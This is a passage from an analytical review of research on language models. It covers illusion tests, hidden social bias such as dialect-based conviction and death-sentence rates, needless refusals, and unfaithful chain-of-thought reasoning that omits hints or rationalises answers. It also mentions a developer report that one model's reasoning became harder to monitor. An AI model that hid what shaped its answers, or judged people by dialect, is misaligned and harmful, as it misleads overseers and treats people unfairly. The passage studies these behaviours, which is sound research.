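Some later models still have this problem. Vo and colleagues also tested GPT-5, which averaged 30.72%, getting 84.72% of the altered chess positions right but only 4.76% of the animals. In *Can LVLMs Uncover the Truth Behind Visual Illusions?*, Zhao, Lyu and colleagues (2026) report scores of 59.22% for GPT-5.5 and 61.39% for Gemini 3.1 Pro on questions about photographs of real-world illusions. Turning on a model's thinking mode didn't consistently help. But their pictures are all genuine illusions, so a low score could reflect weak vision, poor reasoning or a human-like mistake.

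Watanabe (2026), in *Classical visual illusions in vision-language models under an instruction ladder*, tested Claude Sonnet 5.5 and Claude Haiku 5.5, each with thinking off and on. He drew 25 illusions in new colours, sizes and positions. He also drew a reversed version of each and a control without the elements that cause the illusion. For figures with two sides, the reversed version moved the illusion to the other side. He asked about every picture in eight ways. In one, he asked for the physical fact, such as which line is actually longer. In the others, he asked how the picture looked, in some cases after giving a warning or naming the illusion, and in one case after stating the true answer.

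When asked for the physical fact, Sonnet gave the illusory answer less than 1% of the time. Haiku gave it 13% of the time without thinking and 3% with thinking. When asked how the picture looked, both models gave the illusory answer again, even after Watanabe had told them the truth. With thinking on, Sonnet did so 87% of the time.

This is much closer to the human pattern than anything in the earlier tests. A person who has measured the Müller-Lyer lines will also say that they are equal and that one looks longer. These two statements don't conflict, though, because both are true. The model may say that one line looks longer because it looks that way to the model, or because the model has learned how people describe such figures. Watanabe says that his data can't distinguish between these explanations.

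The reversed pictures are his best evidence that the answers depend on more than recognising a figure. When Sonnet named a side after being told the truth, it chose the side that the illusion favours 85% of the time, whereas a fixed preference for one side would give 50%. A model could also produce this result by applying a textbook rule to the direction of the arrowheads. That explanation is less plausible for the "rotating snakes", a still pattern that seems to turn. With thinking on, Sonnet almost always named the direction that the order of light and dark predicts, while Haiku named the same direction whatever the order.

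Watanabe also removed the elements that make two other patterns seem to move, and both models still said the patterns moved or shimmered in 94% to 100% of cases. When he turned the corner shapes outwards in other pictures so that no triangle appeared, the models still reported one in at least 90% of them. For these figures, recognizing the pattern seems to be enough for the models to report the illusion.

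Sonnet's nearly perfect record on physical facts does not show that newer models have stopped letting a famous figure override the picture. In Watanabe's illusions, the physical answer is always the textbook one, such as that the two lines are the same length, so a model could recite it without comparing anything. Sonnet did notice at least 99% of the real 10% differences he included, but these appeared only in control pictures without the misleading elements. He did not test a real difference inside a famous figure, the combination that GPT-5 almost always got wrong.

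## Learned evaluations that depart from a model's stated judgements

Research on social bias compares a model's behaviour with its stated judgement, which makes it a closer parallel than the picture tests to a person's fear of a dog they judge harmless. Researchers ask a model directly what it thinks of a group of people, then measure its evaluation of them indirectly, for example by which words it pairs with the group or whom it picks for a job.

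Psychologists use a similar method with people, the Implicit Association Test (IAT), in which a person sorts words as fast as she can using two keys. Many people with egalitarian views are quicker when a marginalised group shares a key with unpleasant words than when it shares one with pleasant words. *Inference-Time Reasoning Selectively Reduces Implicit Social Bias in Large Language Models* (Apsel and Jones, 2026) notes that IAT scores correlate only weakly with what people say they think, and that psychologists disagree about what the test measures. It may reveal attitudes that people can't or won't admit to, or it may only record which things have often occurred together in a person's surroundings, whatever she believes about them.

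### Pairing words and choosing people

Bai, Wang and colleagues (2025) tested eight models from OpenAI, Anthropic and the Llama family in *Explicitly unbiased large language models still form biased associations*. GPT-4 seemed almost free of bias when questioned directly. It overwhelmingly disagreed with statements such as "women are bad at managing people". When the text didn't contain the answer to a question about two people, GPT-4 identified the question as unanswerable 98% of the time.

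For an indirect measure, they turned the IAT into a prompt. The model receives a shuffled list of words, some about family and some about work, and has to write "Julia" or "Ben" after each. The score is

bias = share of family words given to Julia + share of work words given to Ben − 1

so 1 is a complete stereotype, 0 is no pattern and −1 is the stereotype reversed. (The paper's printed formula divides by how often the model chose each name, but its worked examples use these shares.) When GPT-4 had to label 14 school subjects "boy" or "girl", it gave five of the seven sciences to "boy" and five of the seven humanities to "girl", a score of 5/7 + 5/7 − 1, or 0.43. It gave all eight pleasant words to "white" and all eight unpleasant ones to "black", which scores 1.

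The models showed bias on 19 of 21 topics. The reported statistics imply an average score about 0.42 standard deviations above zero, a small to medium effect. In a second test, which measured bias in decisions, the model wrote short profiles of a married couple, Julia and Ben, and then suggested which of them should lead a workshop on weddings and which should lead one on management. The bias in these decisions was about half as large, at 0.22 standard deviations.

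GPT-4's word pairings also predicted its decisions. The odds of a discriminatory decision were about 2.7 times as high for each one-point rise in its association score. But GPT-4 did both tasks in one prompt, so the pairings were already in its context when it made the decision, and some of the correlation may come from staying consistent with them.

The word test is weak evidence of a conflict because it requires an association. An egalitarian person who had to write "Julia" or "Ben" after "wedding" might well write "Julia" without endorsing the stereotype, because the list offers no other connection. The IAT partly avoids this problem by measuring speed instead of choice, and Bai and colleagues themselves caution against comparing the word test directly with it. The decision test is stronger evidence, although it also asks the model to match two people with two roles. When GPT-4 assessed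 one person at a time, it was less biased, and 91% of its answers supported a woman studying science.

### Judging speakers by their dialect

Hofmann, Kalluri and colleagues (2024), in *AI generates covertly racist decisions about people based on their dialect*, avoided both the forced pairing and any mention of race. They took 2,019 tweets in African American English, each with a translation into Standard American English. "I be so happy when I wake up", for instance, becomes "I am so happy when I wake up". They put each text into a prompt such as "a person who says … tends to be" and measured how probable the model considered various traits as the next word. A trait's association with the dialect is the average, over all pairs, of

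log [ P(trait | African American English) / P(trait | Standard American English) ]

which is positive if the dialect makes the trait more probable. They also used tweets that did not come in matched pairs, and tested 12 versions of five models, from GPT-2 to GPT-4.

GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 most strongly associated positive traits, such as "brilliant", with African Americans when the question named them, but negative traits, such as "lazy", with African American English. The dialect also affected decisions across the models. In hypothetical trials where the only evidence was a text by the defendant, the conviction rate was 68.7% for African American English and 62.1% for Standard American English. In murder cases, the models chose death over life imprisonment 27.7% of the time for African American English and 22.8% for Standard American English. These differences are modest, but the rates should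 not differ at all, because dialect is not evidence of guilt.

To see what training on human feedback does, Hofmann and colleagues compared GPT-3, which had none, with GPT-3.5. They rated the favourability of each model's top traits from −2 to 2. When the prompts named African Americans, the rating rose from 0.22 to 1.05. When the prompts contained text in African American English, it went from −1.15 to −1.03, a change that could easily be chance. They conclude that the training hides prejudice that remains at a deeper level. But developers may just have taught GPT-3.5 how to talk about race and nothing about dialect, since, as the researchers point out, common feedback datasets contain no examples that would teach a model to treat African American English and Standard American English equally.

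Later models still show the effect. In *Side-by-side Comparison Amplifies Dialect Bias in Language Models*, Kondapally, Smerdon and colleagues (2026) had Llama-3.1-8B, DeepSeek-V3 and a small version of GPT-4 rate two dialect versions of the same tweets from 1 to 5 on 12 traits. All three models generally rated the African American English versions worse. When they rated each tweet separately, the gap in articulation ratings was between 0.59 and 0.69 standard deviations. Most gaps widened when the models rated both versions together, by an average of 52% in DeepSeek-V3.

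The largest gaps were in articulation, incoherence and lack of sophistication, which a model could judge partly by how formal the spelling and grammar are. The gap in determination, which has little to do with spelling or grammar, was close to zero when the models rated tweets separately. So some of the effect may come from treating informal writing as poor writing. That would still be unfair to the writer, but it differs from a hidden belief about the writer's character.

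An instruction to rate the tweets fairly reduced the gaps when the tweets appeared together, and reduced them for several traits when the tweets appeared separately, though the results varied from run to run. The reductions are hard to reconcile with an evaluation that instructions cannot change.

Abdullah and Orji (2026) check the size of such effects in *From a River in Gilead to the Inference Distributions*. They gave ten open-weight models 260 sentences in four varieties of English, along with adjectives that a landlord, neighbour or roommate might use. African American English made negative adjectives about 17% more probable on average, a difference of 0.18 standard deviations. The researchers then replaced the dialects with a trivial contrast, such as a person who likes red and a person who likes blue. The effects of dialect were only 1.03 to 1.51 times as large as those of this contrast.

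Much of the measured effect's size could therefore come from almost any change in wording. For Nigerian Pidgin, both "loud" and "quiet" became more probable, which doesn't amount to a stereotype. Abdullah and Orji rely instead on the pattern of the results, which is fairly convincing for African American English. In the roommate scenario, all ten models associated that dialect with more negative adjectives. Hofmann and colleagues had also tested Appalachian English and text with added noise, and found that a general bias against nonstandard writing couldn't explain their results.

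### Whether the model connects the two questions

The stated judgement in these studies is about African Americans, while the indirect measure is about whoever wrote a tweet. The two conflict only if the model connects the tweet's writer with African Americans.

Sun, Mao and colleagues (2025), in *Aligned but Blind*, offer evidence that models may fail to connect a task with their stated judgements about race. They compared the internal representations of aligned models, which are trained to follow human values, with those of unaligned counterparts. When the context was ambiguous, the aligned models failed to represent race in their early layers. *Aligned but Blind* reports that alignment increased bias on word-association tasks, and suggests that the failure to represent race leaves the models' safeguards inactive. If so, the model never applies its egalitarian judgement. The failure would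 be closer to overlooking the boat's capacity in the altered river-crossing puzzle than to fearing a dog one judges harmless.

If the bias arose only because models overlooked the dialect, pointing it out should reduce the bias. Kondapally and colleagues tested this by labelling each tweet with its dialect. The labels reduced the gaps in Llama and DeepSeek when the models rated tweets separately, but widened them in DeepSeek and the GPT model when the tweets appeared together. A dialect label isn't quite a statement of the writer's race, but the second result suggests that at least some of the bias persists even when the relevant fact is explicit.

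### What reasoning does to a stereotype

Apsel and Jones repeated Bai and colleagues' word test on newer models, with and without reasoning. They used the 15 stereotypes that had produced consistent bias and tested each one 50 times per condition.

| Model | Average bias without reasoning | Average bias with reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 without, o3 with | 0.413 | 0.130 |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 0.589 | 0.181 |
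| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.519 | 0.491 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 0.462 | 0.461 |

The first row compares two different models, so reasoning may not be the only cause of the drop. Claude's drop is better evidence because it came from switching reasoning on in a single model. Across the four families, reasoning reduced bias most when the words linked race with guilt or gender with careers. It had almost no effect on bias about skin tone and body weight, perhaps because words like "light" and "thin" have many uses unrelated to people.

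In a second experiment, Apsel and Jones used neutral words that often appear near pleasant or unpleasant ones. "Cause", for example, often appears near words like "damage" and "illness", and "restore" near words like "peace" and "health". Without reasoning, the models tended to pair words like "cause" with unpleasant words and words like "restore" with pleasant ones, and reasoning didn't significantly change this. Apsel and Jones suggest that reasoning brings in values that developers emphasised in training but doesn't affect other associations. The experiment used only eight such neutral words, but the result counts against the idea that reasoning weakens all learned associations.

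For Claude, the association looks like a default that reasoning can correct. Gemini and Llama are harder to interpret because Apsel and Jones did not analyse the models' written reasoning. If Gemini wrote that the pairings were stereotypes and then produced them anyway, the association persisted despite its reasoning. But Gemini may never have considered whether they were stereotypes, in which case its reasoning did not conflict with the association.

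*Evaluating Social Biases in LLM Reasoning* (Wu, Tao and colleagues, 2025) examined the reasoning of two smaller models that learned to reason from DeepSeek-R1's output, and compared them with ordinary instruction-following models of the same size. In one question, a grandfather and granddaughter are trying to book a cab on Uber, and the model has to say who was uncomfortable using the phone. The text doesn't give enough information to tell, so the right answer is "undetermined". The 8-billion-parameter reasoning model restated the scene, then reasoned that an older man is probably less used to smartphones, and chose the grandfather.

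To find out how common this was, Wu and colleagues had GPT-4o score each reasoning step on questions about age from 0 (no bias) to 4 (extreme bias). When the final answer was wrong, scores often started at 0 and rose as the reasoning moved towards a stereotype. Most steps leading to right answers scored 0, though one or two were sometimes biased. In some of these cases, the model noted the bias, rejected it and returned to the text.

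The researchers then gave the reasoning to the instruction-following models, with and without the steps that GPT-4o had marked as biased. On questions that these models had got right by themselves but the reasoning models had got wrong, the full reasoning reduced accuracy to 5% for the smaller model and 16% for the larger. Without the marked steps, accuracy was 57% and 88%.

This shows that the removed steps influenced the answers, but it is weaker evidence that stereotypes were the reason. GPT-4o was given the correct answer when it scored the steps, so it may have marked some as biased because they led to a wrong answer. No human checked its scores. Removing an argument for a wrong answer would help even if the argument wasn't prejudiced. Even after the removal, the smaller model missed 43% of the questions it had originally answered correctly.

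Wu and colleagues' overall results are more mixed than their claim that reasoning often amplifies stereotypes. On questions without enough information, the smaller reasoning model was wrong 10% of the time and its non-reasoning counterpart 18%. The larger reasoning model did slightly better than its counterpart overall but worse on questions about age, where it was wrong 23% of the time compared with 13%. In the cases that got worse, the stereotype appeared during the reasoning, much as the answer 26 appeared while Claude Opus 4 reasoned about two games. Wu and colleagues didn't collect direct answers from the reasoning models, so we can't tell whether the stereotype was already their fast evaluation.

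### Refusing a harmless request

A refusal may be a better analogue of fear, since it is a way of avoiding something. Suppose a user asks how to kill a frozen program and the model declines to help with killing. If the model represented the request as violent, it made an ordinary mistake, like someone who avoids a dog because she wrongly believes it bites. The refusal would resemble a recalcitrant emotion only if the model had represented the request as harmless and declined anyway.

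To test whether a model refused a harmless request because it judged the request harmful, researchers can look for separate signs of harm and refusal in its activations during the refusal. Asking the model whether the request is harmful doesn't settle the matter, because the question starts a new run with different text. If researchers find both signs, they can use steering to check whether the two have different effects. Strengthening the sign of harm should make the model describe a harmless request as dangerous, while strengthening the sign of refusal should make it decline the request but still describe it as harmless. If the sign of refusal could never appear without the sign of harm, every needless refusal would be a misjudgement of harm.

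Bai and colleagues' figures show that refusal can depend on how someone phrases a request. Models refused 20% of the decision tests, most often those on guilt and weapons, but none of the word-association tests on the same topics. The refusals had some justification, since the decision tests invited discrimination. The figures don't show whether the models represented either task as harmful.

According to Abdullah and Orji, Himelstein and colleagues (2026) found biased preferences between groups in the hidden layers of ten models before the models produced any output, and concluded that alignment suppresses the expression of these preferences without removing them. In this case, an acceptable reply hides an objectionable evaluation. A needless refusal would also require a mismatch between what a model represents and what it does, but the hidden evaluation would be harmless and the reply unhelpful.

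A representation of fear in a model's activations would be weak evidence for the comparison by itself, because a model needs one to write about frightened characters. It would support the comparison if it became active on requests that the model represented as harmless, and if weakening it changed how the model described or handled those requests. These results would be evidence about what the representation does, not about whether the model feels anything.

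### Whether a stated judgement is a judgement

These comparisons all assume that a model's statement expresses a judgement and is not just a sentence that training rewarded. Otherwise, the model has one habit for answering questions about equality and another for choosing workshop leaders, and the two do not conflict.

*What to make of implicit biases in LLM output?* (2024), a blog post about Bai and colleagues' work, describes how a model's learned evaluations could depart from its stated judgements. Fine-tuning, the further training a model receives after it has learned to predict text, changes its responses to certain kinds of input, but the new preferences largely disappear with other kinds. Hofmann and colleagues' comparison of GPT-3 with GPT-3.5 fits this description well, because training improved what the model wrote about African Americans but left its treatment of their dialect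 much the same.

The objection also applies to the biased response. Calling the association with dialect the model's "deeper" attitude assumes that one of the two habits is more genuine. Gendler's term "alief", which means an automatic association that a person needn't endorse, may describe the biased response better.

Models' assessments of their own bias don't resolve the matter. When Bai and colleagues asked GPT-4 to check its biased responses, it mostly failed to notice the bias. *Could you be wrong* (2025) reports that ChatGPT immediately pointed out the bias in its word pairings when prompted to reconsider them. Differences in the model or the prompt may explain the conflicting results. A model's admission of bias could also be as much a product of training as its original statement.

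A judgement should affect more than the answer to the question that elicits it. If a model says that dialect is irrelevant to guilt, and this is its judgement, it should also object when a fictional juror relies on a defendant's accent, and leave dialect out when it drafts rules for weighing testimony. If the model receives a good reason to make an exception, such as a case that depends on identifying a voice, its statement and these other decisions should change together. Training could have covered some of these tasks, so an experiment would need unfamiliar ones.

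The model would then have to judge a defendant in the same run, with its stated view still in the context. If dialect still shifted the verdict while the view governed all the model's other decisions, a learned evaluation would conflict with a judgement. Steering the activations that carry the view could strengthen the case if it changed those other decisions but not the effect of dialect. If the view influenced only the model's answers to direct questions about prejudice, the objection would stand.

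Apsel and Jones's result for Claude meets part of the first requirement. Claude wasn't asked to be fair or to give its opinion, yet reasoning made its word pairings much less stereotyped, so something it had learned about stereotypes affected a task that didn't mention them. But the stereotyping mostly disappeared. A counterpart to the fear of a harmless dog would need a model whose view has as much influence as Claude's did, but whose biased response persists.

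## Whether the written reasoning reports what decided the answer

In the clearest conflicts so far, the evidence was in what the model wrote. Claude Opus 4, for example, worked out that there were two games and then answered 26. But a habit could settle an answer without leaving such evidence. Suppose a model leans towards "No" before it starts to reason, and every step it then writes supports "No". A reader couldn't tell from the text that the leaning came first, and because nothing in the text opposes the leaning, the case counts as neither divergence nor persistence.

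Researchers call a chain of thought faithful if it states the factors that influenced the answer. They usually can't observe those factors directly, so many introduce one themselves and check whether the model mentions it.

### Hints that the model doesn't mention

Turpin and colleagues introduced this method in *Language Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2023). As Young recounts in *Lie to Me* (2026), they added biasing features to prompts from BIG-Bench Hard, a set of hard tasks. In some prompts, the right answers to the solved examples followed a positional pattern, and in others an authority figure suggested an answer. These features influenced the models' answers but didn't appear in their explanations.

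Imagine that a model answers B to a chemistry question, but C when the prompt adds that an expert favours C. If it derives C from chemical principles and never mentions the expert, its reasoning omits something that probably made a difference. Researchers can then calculate

disclosure rate = changed answers whose reasoning acknowledges the hint / all answers changed by the hint

Chen and colleagues applied the test to reasoning models in *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025). They used six kinds of hint, including a suggestion from the user, a visual pattern and information obtained unethically. Young reports that Claude 3.7 Sonnet disclosed the hint 25% of the time and DeepSeek-R1 39% of the time. *From Decorative to Load-Bearing* (2026) summarises the same work as finding rates below 20%, but neither model's overall rate can be that low if Young's figures are right.

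According to Young, the chains of thought that left out the hint were longer than those that acknowledged it. Chen and colleagues found that when reinforcement learning made models exploit hints more, the models mentioned doing so less than 2% of the time. This is unsurprising if the reward depended only on the answer.

Young repeated the test on 12 open-weight models, using the same six kinds of hint and 498 questions. Disclosure ranged from 39.7% for Seed-1.6-Flash to 89.9% for DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale. Disclosure was lowest for hints that the model had already given a particular answer (35.5%) and for suggestions from the user (53.9%).

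A keyword search found acknowledgements of the hint in about 87.5% of the models' reasoning but only 28.6% of their final replies. Young takes this as a sign that models recognise the hint's influence and suppress it in the reply. But the replies may omit the hint just because they are usually much shorter than the reasoning.

### Yes to both questions, or No to both

Experiments with planted hints show that models can omit an influence from their written reasoning, but few users write prompts that contain such hints. In *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning in the Wild Is Not Always Faithful*, Arcuschin, Janiak and colleagues (2026) looked for influences that occur without a planted hint. They asked models ordinary questions of the form "Is X bigger than Y?" and, in separate runs, "Is Y bigger than X?" The correct answer is Yes to exactly one of the two.

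One pair of questions compared the Ajay River in India with the Salar de Arizaro, a salt flat in Argentina. When asked whether the river was south of the salt flat, Gemini 2.5 Flash reasoned that India is in the Northern Hemisphere and Argentina in the Southern, and it correctly answered No in 198 of 200 runs. The same reasoning should have led it to answer Yes when asked whether the salt flat was south of the river, but it often argued that "south of" means little for places on different continents, and it answered No in 126 of 200 runs. It never mentioned that the order of the two names affected which standard it used.

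In other pairs, the models applied the same standard to both questions but changed the facts. Gemini 1.5 Pro said Yes both when asked whether Robert Jordan's *The Great Hunt* is longer than Mark Danielewski's *House of Leaves* and when asked the reverse. It put *House of Leaves* at about 700 pages each time. It put *The Great Hunt* at over 800 pages in seven of ten answers when asked whether that book was longer, and at about 600 in all ten answers when asked whether *House of Leaves* was longer.

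The full test had 4,834 pairs of questions on topics such as film lengths, ages at death and the locations of towns. Each model answered every question ten times, reasoning step by step. Arcuschin and colleagues flagged a pair as unfaithful only if the model was at least 50 percentage points more accurate on one question than on the other. That requires at least 15 of the 20 answers to be the same, such as ten Yeses to one question and five to the other. Its answers across all questions of that type also had to lean at least five percentage points towards Yes or No, and its errors in the pair had to be in the same direction.

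| Developer | Share of pairs flagged as unfaithful |
|---|---|
| OpenAI | GPT-4o-mini 13.49%; ChatGPT-4o 0.49%; GPT-4o 0.37% |
| Anthropic | Claude 3.5 Haiku 7.42%; Claude 3.7 Sonnet 1.84%; Claude 3.5 Sonnet v2 0.45% |
| Anthropic, with extended thinking | Claude 3.7 Sonnet 0.25% (64,000-token budget) and 0.04% (1,024-token budget) |
| Google | Gemini 1.5 Pro 6.54%; Gemini 2.5 Flash 2.17%; Gemini 2.5 Pro 0.14% |
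| Alibaba | Qwen 32B 4.50% |
| Meta | Llama 3.1 70B 3.25%; Llama 3.3 70B Instruct 2.09% |
| DeepSeek | DeepSeek V3 1.23%; DeepSeek R1 0.37% |

Most models were therefore consistent on nearly all pairs. Claude's very low rate of inconsistency with the smaller thinking budget is partly due to caution. With that budget, it declined to give a clear answer at least once on 27.1% of the questions, compared with 6.5% with the larger budget. The larger budget sometimes led it to invent grounds for an answer instead of declining.

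GPT-4o-mini and Llama 3.3 70B favoured Yes for some types of question and No for others, although Yes was the right answer to half the questions of each type. In Llama, a probe could partly predict the leaning for a type of question before the reasoning began. The pretrained Llama 3.1 70B, which had no training to follow instructions, had more flagged pairs than its instruction-trained counterpart, so a habit of pleasing users can't fully explain the pattern.

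### Noise, ambiguity and missing knowledge

Inconsistent answers could also come from chance. A model that picked Yes or No at random would give at least 15 matching answers in about 4% of pairs. That rate is higher than 12 of the 16 entries in the table. The requirement that the model lean one way across a type of question rules out this explanation, because random answers would almost never lean by five points over so many questions.

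For the eight entries with low rates, Arcuschin and colleagues also collected 100 answers to each question in the flagged pairs. On average, 76% of an entry's flagged pairs still met the conditions. Two of the entries had only nine flagged pairs between them, and all nine still met the conditions, which raises the average. So chance probably explains some of the flagged pairs in the most consistent models, but not most of them.

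Ambiguous questions are harder to rule out as a cause. Claude 3.7 Sonnet answered both that the city of Mérida was smaller than Pavlohrad and that Pavlohrad was smaller than Mérida, but it used different boundaries for Mérida, whose area differs between two editions of Wikipedia. The researchers filtered out ambiguous pairs, and one of them then checked a sample by hand without seeing the filter's verdicts and found that about 2% of the remaining pairs were still ambiguous. That is much lower than GPT-4o-mini's 13.49% rate of inconsistent answers, but higher than the rate for most of the other OpenAI and Anthropic entries. If ambiguous pairs were especially likely to produce inconsistent answers, they could explain much of the remaining inconsistency in those models.

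Two more controls suggest that ambiguity isn't the whole explanation. With new pairs of places that differed in latitude but barely in longitude, or the reverse, GPT-4o-mini's rate was still 9.06%, although GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Pro had no flagged pairs. When models could answer "N/A", Claude 3.5 Haiku's rate fell from 7.42% to 4.76%, but GPT-4o-mini's fell only to 12.81%.

Many of the questions were also about obscure subjects, so the leaning may not have overridden anything the model knew. Claude 3.7 Sonnet with extended thinking said Yes in all 25 runs when asked whether the film *Taal* came out later than *Puratchikkaaran*, and in 23 of 25 runs when asked the reverse. It correctly dated *Taal* to 1999 but dated *Puratchikkaaran* before or after that year to fit its answer. When the researchers asked directly for *Puratchikkaaran*'s release date, Claude said it didn't know when extended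 thinking was off, and gave dates from 1987 to 2013 when it was on.

If Claude had simply guessed a date each time, it would have given a mixture of Yes and No to both questions. Something about the question must have influenced the date. The model may have leaned towards Yes and then invented support for it. Or the phrase "released later than" may have led it to produce a later date for whichever film was named first, in which case the reasoning would have produced the answer. Arcuschin and colleagues acknowledge this second possibility and say that they haven't established the direction of causation.

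The salt-flat example is better evidence of a leaning because the model used the same facts to argue both ways. The eight models with at least 30 flagged pairs switched arguments without changing the facts in a median of 18% of those pairs, and changed only the facts in a median of 52%.

In some pairs, the reasoning stays the same but the model fails to reverse its final Yes or No. In one of the two runs, the reasoning therefore supports the opposite answer, so these pairs are not rationalisations. If the leaning determined the answer the model gave in that run, they are cases of persistence. Arcuschin and colleagues call this pattern less prevalent, but in their own breakdown it appears in 93.7% of the flagged pairs for Claude 3.7 Sonnet without thinking and 68.8% for GPT-4o-mini. However, another model sorted the pairs, and it agreed only moderately with a second rater. The example they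 print is also unclear, because the reasoning supports its "No" if the questions were in the order given.

### Rationalisation in people and in models

Arcuschin and colleagues compare their findings to motivated reasoning. An interviewer who favours a former classmate might stress experience when the classmate has more of it and potential when he has less. She picks the standard that gives the result she wants, much as Gemini dropped the comparison of hemispheres when it no longer led to No.

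But the interviewer has a motive, and there is no obvious reason for a model to be biased toward answering No to a question about rivers. She might also remember both interviews and notice that she had changed her standard. The model answered the two questions in separate runs, so it could not compare its answers.

Rationalisation also differs from recalcitrant fear. A model whose reasoning supports No each time is more like someone who has talked herself into believing that the dog is dangerous, so that her judgement no longer opposes her fear. Gemini's answer to the reversed question shows that it could have answered both questions correctly. This is evidence of a conflict between a habit and an ability, but not that the habit overrode a judgement the model had reached in the same run.

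*Emergent Unfaithfulness* (2026) describes models that departed from a source text when they should have stayed faithful to it. In 65.1% of its chains of thought on one set of sources, Claude Sonnet first argued that the source was misinformation. GPT-4o's most common failure was to discuss the document's structure without mentioning the departure. The paper considers Claude's pattern dangerous because it looks responsible to anyone who can't see the original instruction. But Claude at least gave a reason for departing from the source, and the classification doesn't rule out that this was the real reason.

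### Causes that work through the reasoning

A model's written reasoning can omit a cause of its answer and still be how the model reached it. Suppose an expert's suggestion of C leads the model to try a formula it would otherwise have overlooked, and the formula gives C. The hint affected the answer only by changing the calculation. If the model writes out that calculation without mentioning the hint, its reasoning is incomplete but not fabricated. This could easily happen with useful hints. Young cites a study of 445 logic puzzles in which Cornish and Rogers found that DeepSeek-R1 acknowledged 94.6% of harmful hints but under 2% of helpful ones.

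Researchers have to interfere with the reasoning to find out whether it affects the answer. Young describes experiments in which Lanham and colleagues (2023) cut short Claude models' reasoning or inserted mistakes. The answers depended on the reasoning much more in some tasks than in others. *Legibility is Not Interpretability* (2026) measures how far each step shifts the eventual answer. When models without a thinking mode answered wrongly, they were locked into the wrong answer from the start only 1–3% of the time. The thinking model was locked in from the start in 12.4% of its wrong answers, and it more often approached the wrong answer gradually than suddenly.

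Those results are hard to reconcile with the idea that models usually choose an answer first and then write reasoning to justify it. They don't rule this out for Yes-or-No comparisons, where there may be little to calculate and an initial leaning can more easily determine the answer.

Mathematics offers a different kind of mismatch. Arcuschin and colleagues examined correct answers to problems from the Putnam, a difficult university competition. One problem asks for which positive whole numbers n there are positive whole numbers a, b and c such that

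2aⁿ + 3bⁿ = 4cⁿ

Claude 3.7 Sonnet, without extended thinking, tested one example for n = 2, which failed, and then wrote that "careful examination of the constraints" ruled out every n ≥ 2. Its answer, n = 1, was correct, but its response contained no such examination. When the researchers gave it the step in a new chat, it identified the deduction as invalid.

The stated argument can't have justified the answer, so the model may have guessed it, recalled it or calculated it without writing down the steps. Recall of a published solution can't explain every such case. The researchers' method flagged 17 cases in the 2024 exam, which was newer than the models' training data, and a manual check confirmed 14 of them. All three thinking models took these shortcuts less often than their counterparts without thinking.

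### Disclosure in newer models

DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale's 89.9% is much higher than the 39% that Chen and colleagues reported for DeepSeek-R1, but some of the gap may come from differences in how the two studies judged disclosure. Young found that three ways of classifying the same 10,276 cases gave overall rates up to 12.9 points apart.

Models may also disclose a hint more readily when it is in the question than when they find it elsewhere. *Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness of Reasoning Models Varies with Where and How Preference Cues...* (Gema, Rajani and colleagues, 2026) tested 15 open-weight models, including DeepSeek V4 Pro and Kimi K2.6. In one scenario, a user asks about a county vote on resettling Afghan refugees, and a cue in the prompt reveals the user's politics. The cue was either in the user's message or in a tool's output, and it either stated the preference or implied it through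 items such as emails.

Reasoning counted as disclosure only if it stated a decision to tailor the answer to the user's preference. Mentioning the preference wasn't enough, since a model can note that a user is conservative without saying that it will write a conservative answer. All 15 models stated such a decision less often when the cue came through a tool than when it was in the user's message, and less often when they had to infer the preference. The gap between message and tool ranged from 8 percentage points in GLM 5.2 to 77 in OLMo 3.1-32B.

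Part of that gap may exist because tool cues influenced fewer answers, rather than because the model concealed their influence. The cues pointed each way equally often, so an answer that took a side regardless of the cue would match it about half the time. Overall, 58% of answers matched a preference stated in the user's message, and 43% matched one implied by a tool. If tool cues had less influence, fewer of the matching answers involved an influence that the model could disclose. Gema and colleagues reduced this problem by counting a case only if the model had taken no firm position in a corresponding run without the cue, but a model that stays neutral in one run may take a side in the next even without a cue.

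Undisclosed tailoring became less common in the GPT-OSS models at higher reasoning effort, but didn't clearly change in DeepSeek V4 Pro. An instruction to say how each source had shaped the answer narrowed the gap in openness between cues in the user's message and cues from a tool in seven models. In four of those, the gap narrowed mainly because the models became less open about cues in the user's message.

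Developers' reports on their closed models differ. Anthropic describes Claude Opus 4.8's written reasoning as a good reflection of its subsequent behaviour. This is a weaker claim than faithfulness, because a model that argues for No and then answers No would fit that description even if a leaning, rather than the argument, had determined the answer. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) reports that GPT-6 Astra's reasoning is harder to monitor than GPT-5.6 Sol's, largely based on tests in which the model was told to evade monitors.

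## Answers found in a model's activations before it reasons

A model's leaning toward an answer might show in its activations even if it never appears in its written reasoning, as Llama's partly did for some types of question. In *Post-Hoc Reasoning in Chain of Thought*, Cox, Kianersi and Garriga-Alonso (2026) tried to predict a model's answer to each individual question from its activations, without planting a hint in the prompt.

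They use "pre-committed answer" to mean a final answer already settled in the activations before the chain of thought begins, and "post-hoc reasoning" to mean the text that follows it.

### Reading the answer before the first word

Cox and colleagues tested five non-reasoning models from Google's Gemma 2 and Alibaba's Qwen 2.5 families, with 1.5 to 9 billion parameters. The models answered four kinds of yes-or-no questions: whether a sentence contains an anachronism (a man at the bombardment of Iwo Jima speaks into his iPhone), whether an action is socially acceptable, whether a sentence about sport is plausible, and whether a statement fits a description, such as the order of three books on a shelf. Every prompt ended with "Let's think step by step:". The researchers recorded the activations at the final colon, before the model had written anything.

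Their probe is very simple. They let a model reason its way through 500 training questions and sorted the questions by its final answer. They then averaged the activations in each group and subtracted one average from the other:

w = μ(yes) − μ(no)

The result, w, is a direction in the model's activations that leads from a typical "no" question to a typical "yes" question. This is a difference-of-means probe. For a new question with activations x, the score is the cosine of the angle between x and w,

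s = (x · w) / (|x| |w|)

so a higher score predicts a "yes". The researchers shuffled which of the options A and B meant "yes", so a preference for one letter couldn't help the probe.

They measured the probe's success by its AUC ("area under the curve"). This is the probability that the probe gives a higher score to a randomly chosen question the model went on to answer "yes" than to a randomly chosen one the model answered "no". A useless probe has an AUC of 0.5 and a perfect one has an AUC of 1.

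The table gives the range over the five models for each task. The third column is the average over the models. The last two columns come from experiments on the reasoning itself.

| Task | AUC before reasoning | Accuracy gained by reasoning | Answers changed when the reasoning was removed | Answers changed by misleading reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anachronisms | 0.988–1.000 | 1.2 points | 2–14% | 52–78% |
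| Social acceptability | 0.993–0.998 | −0.2 points | 0–2% | 10–38% |
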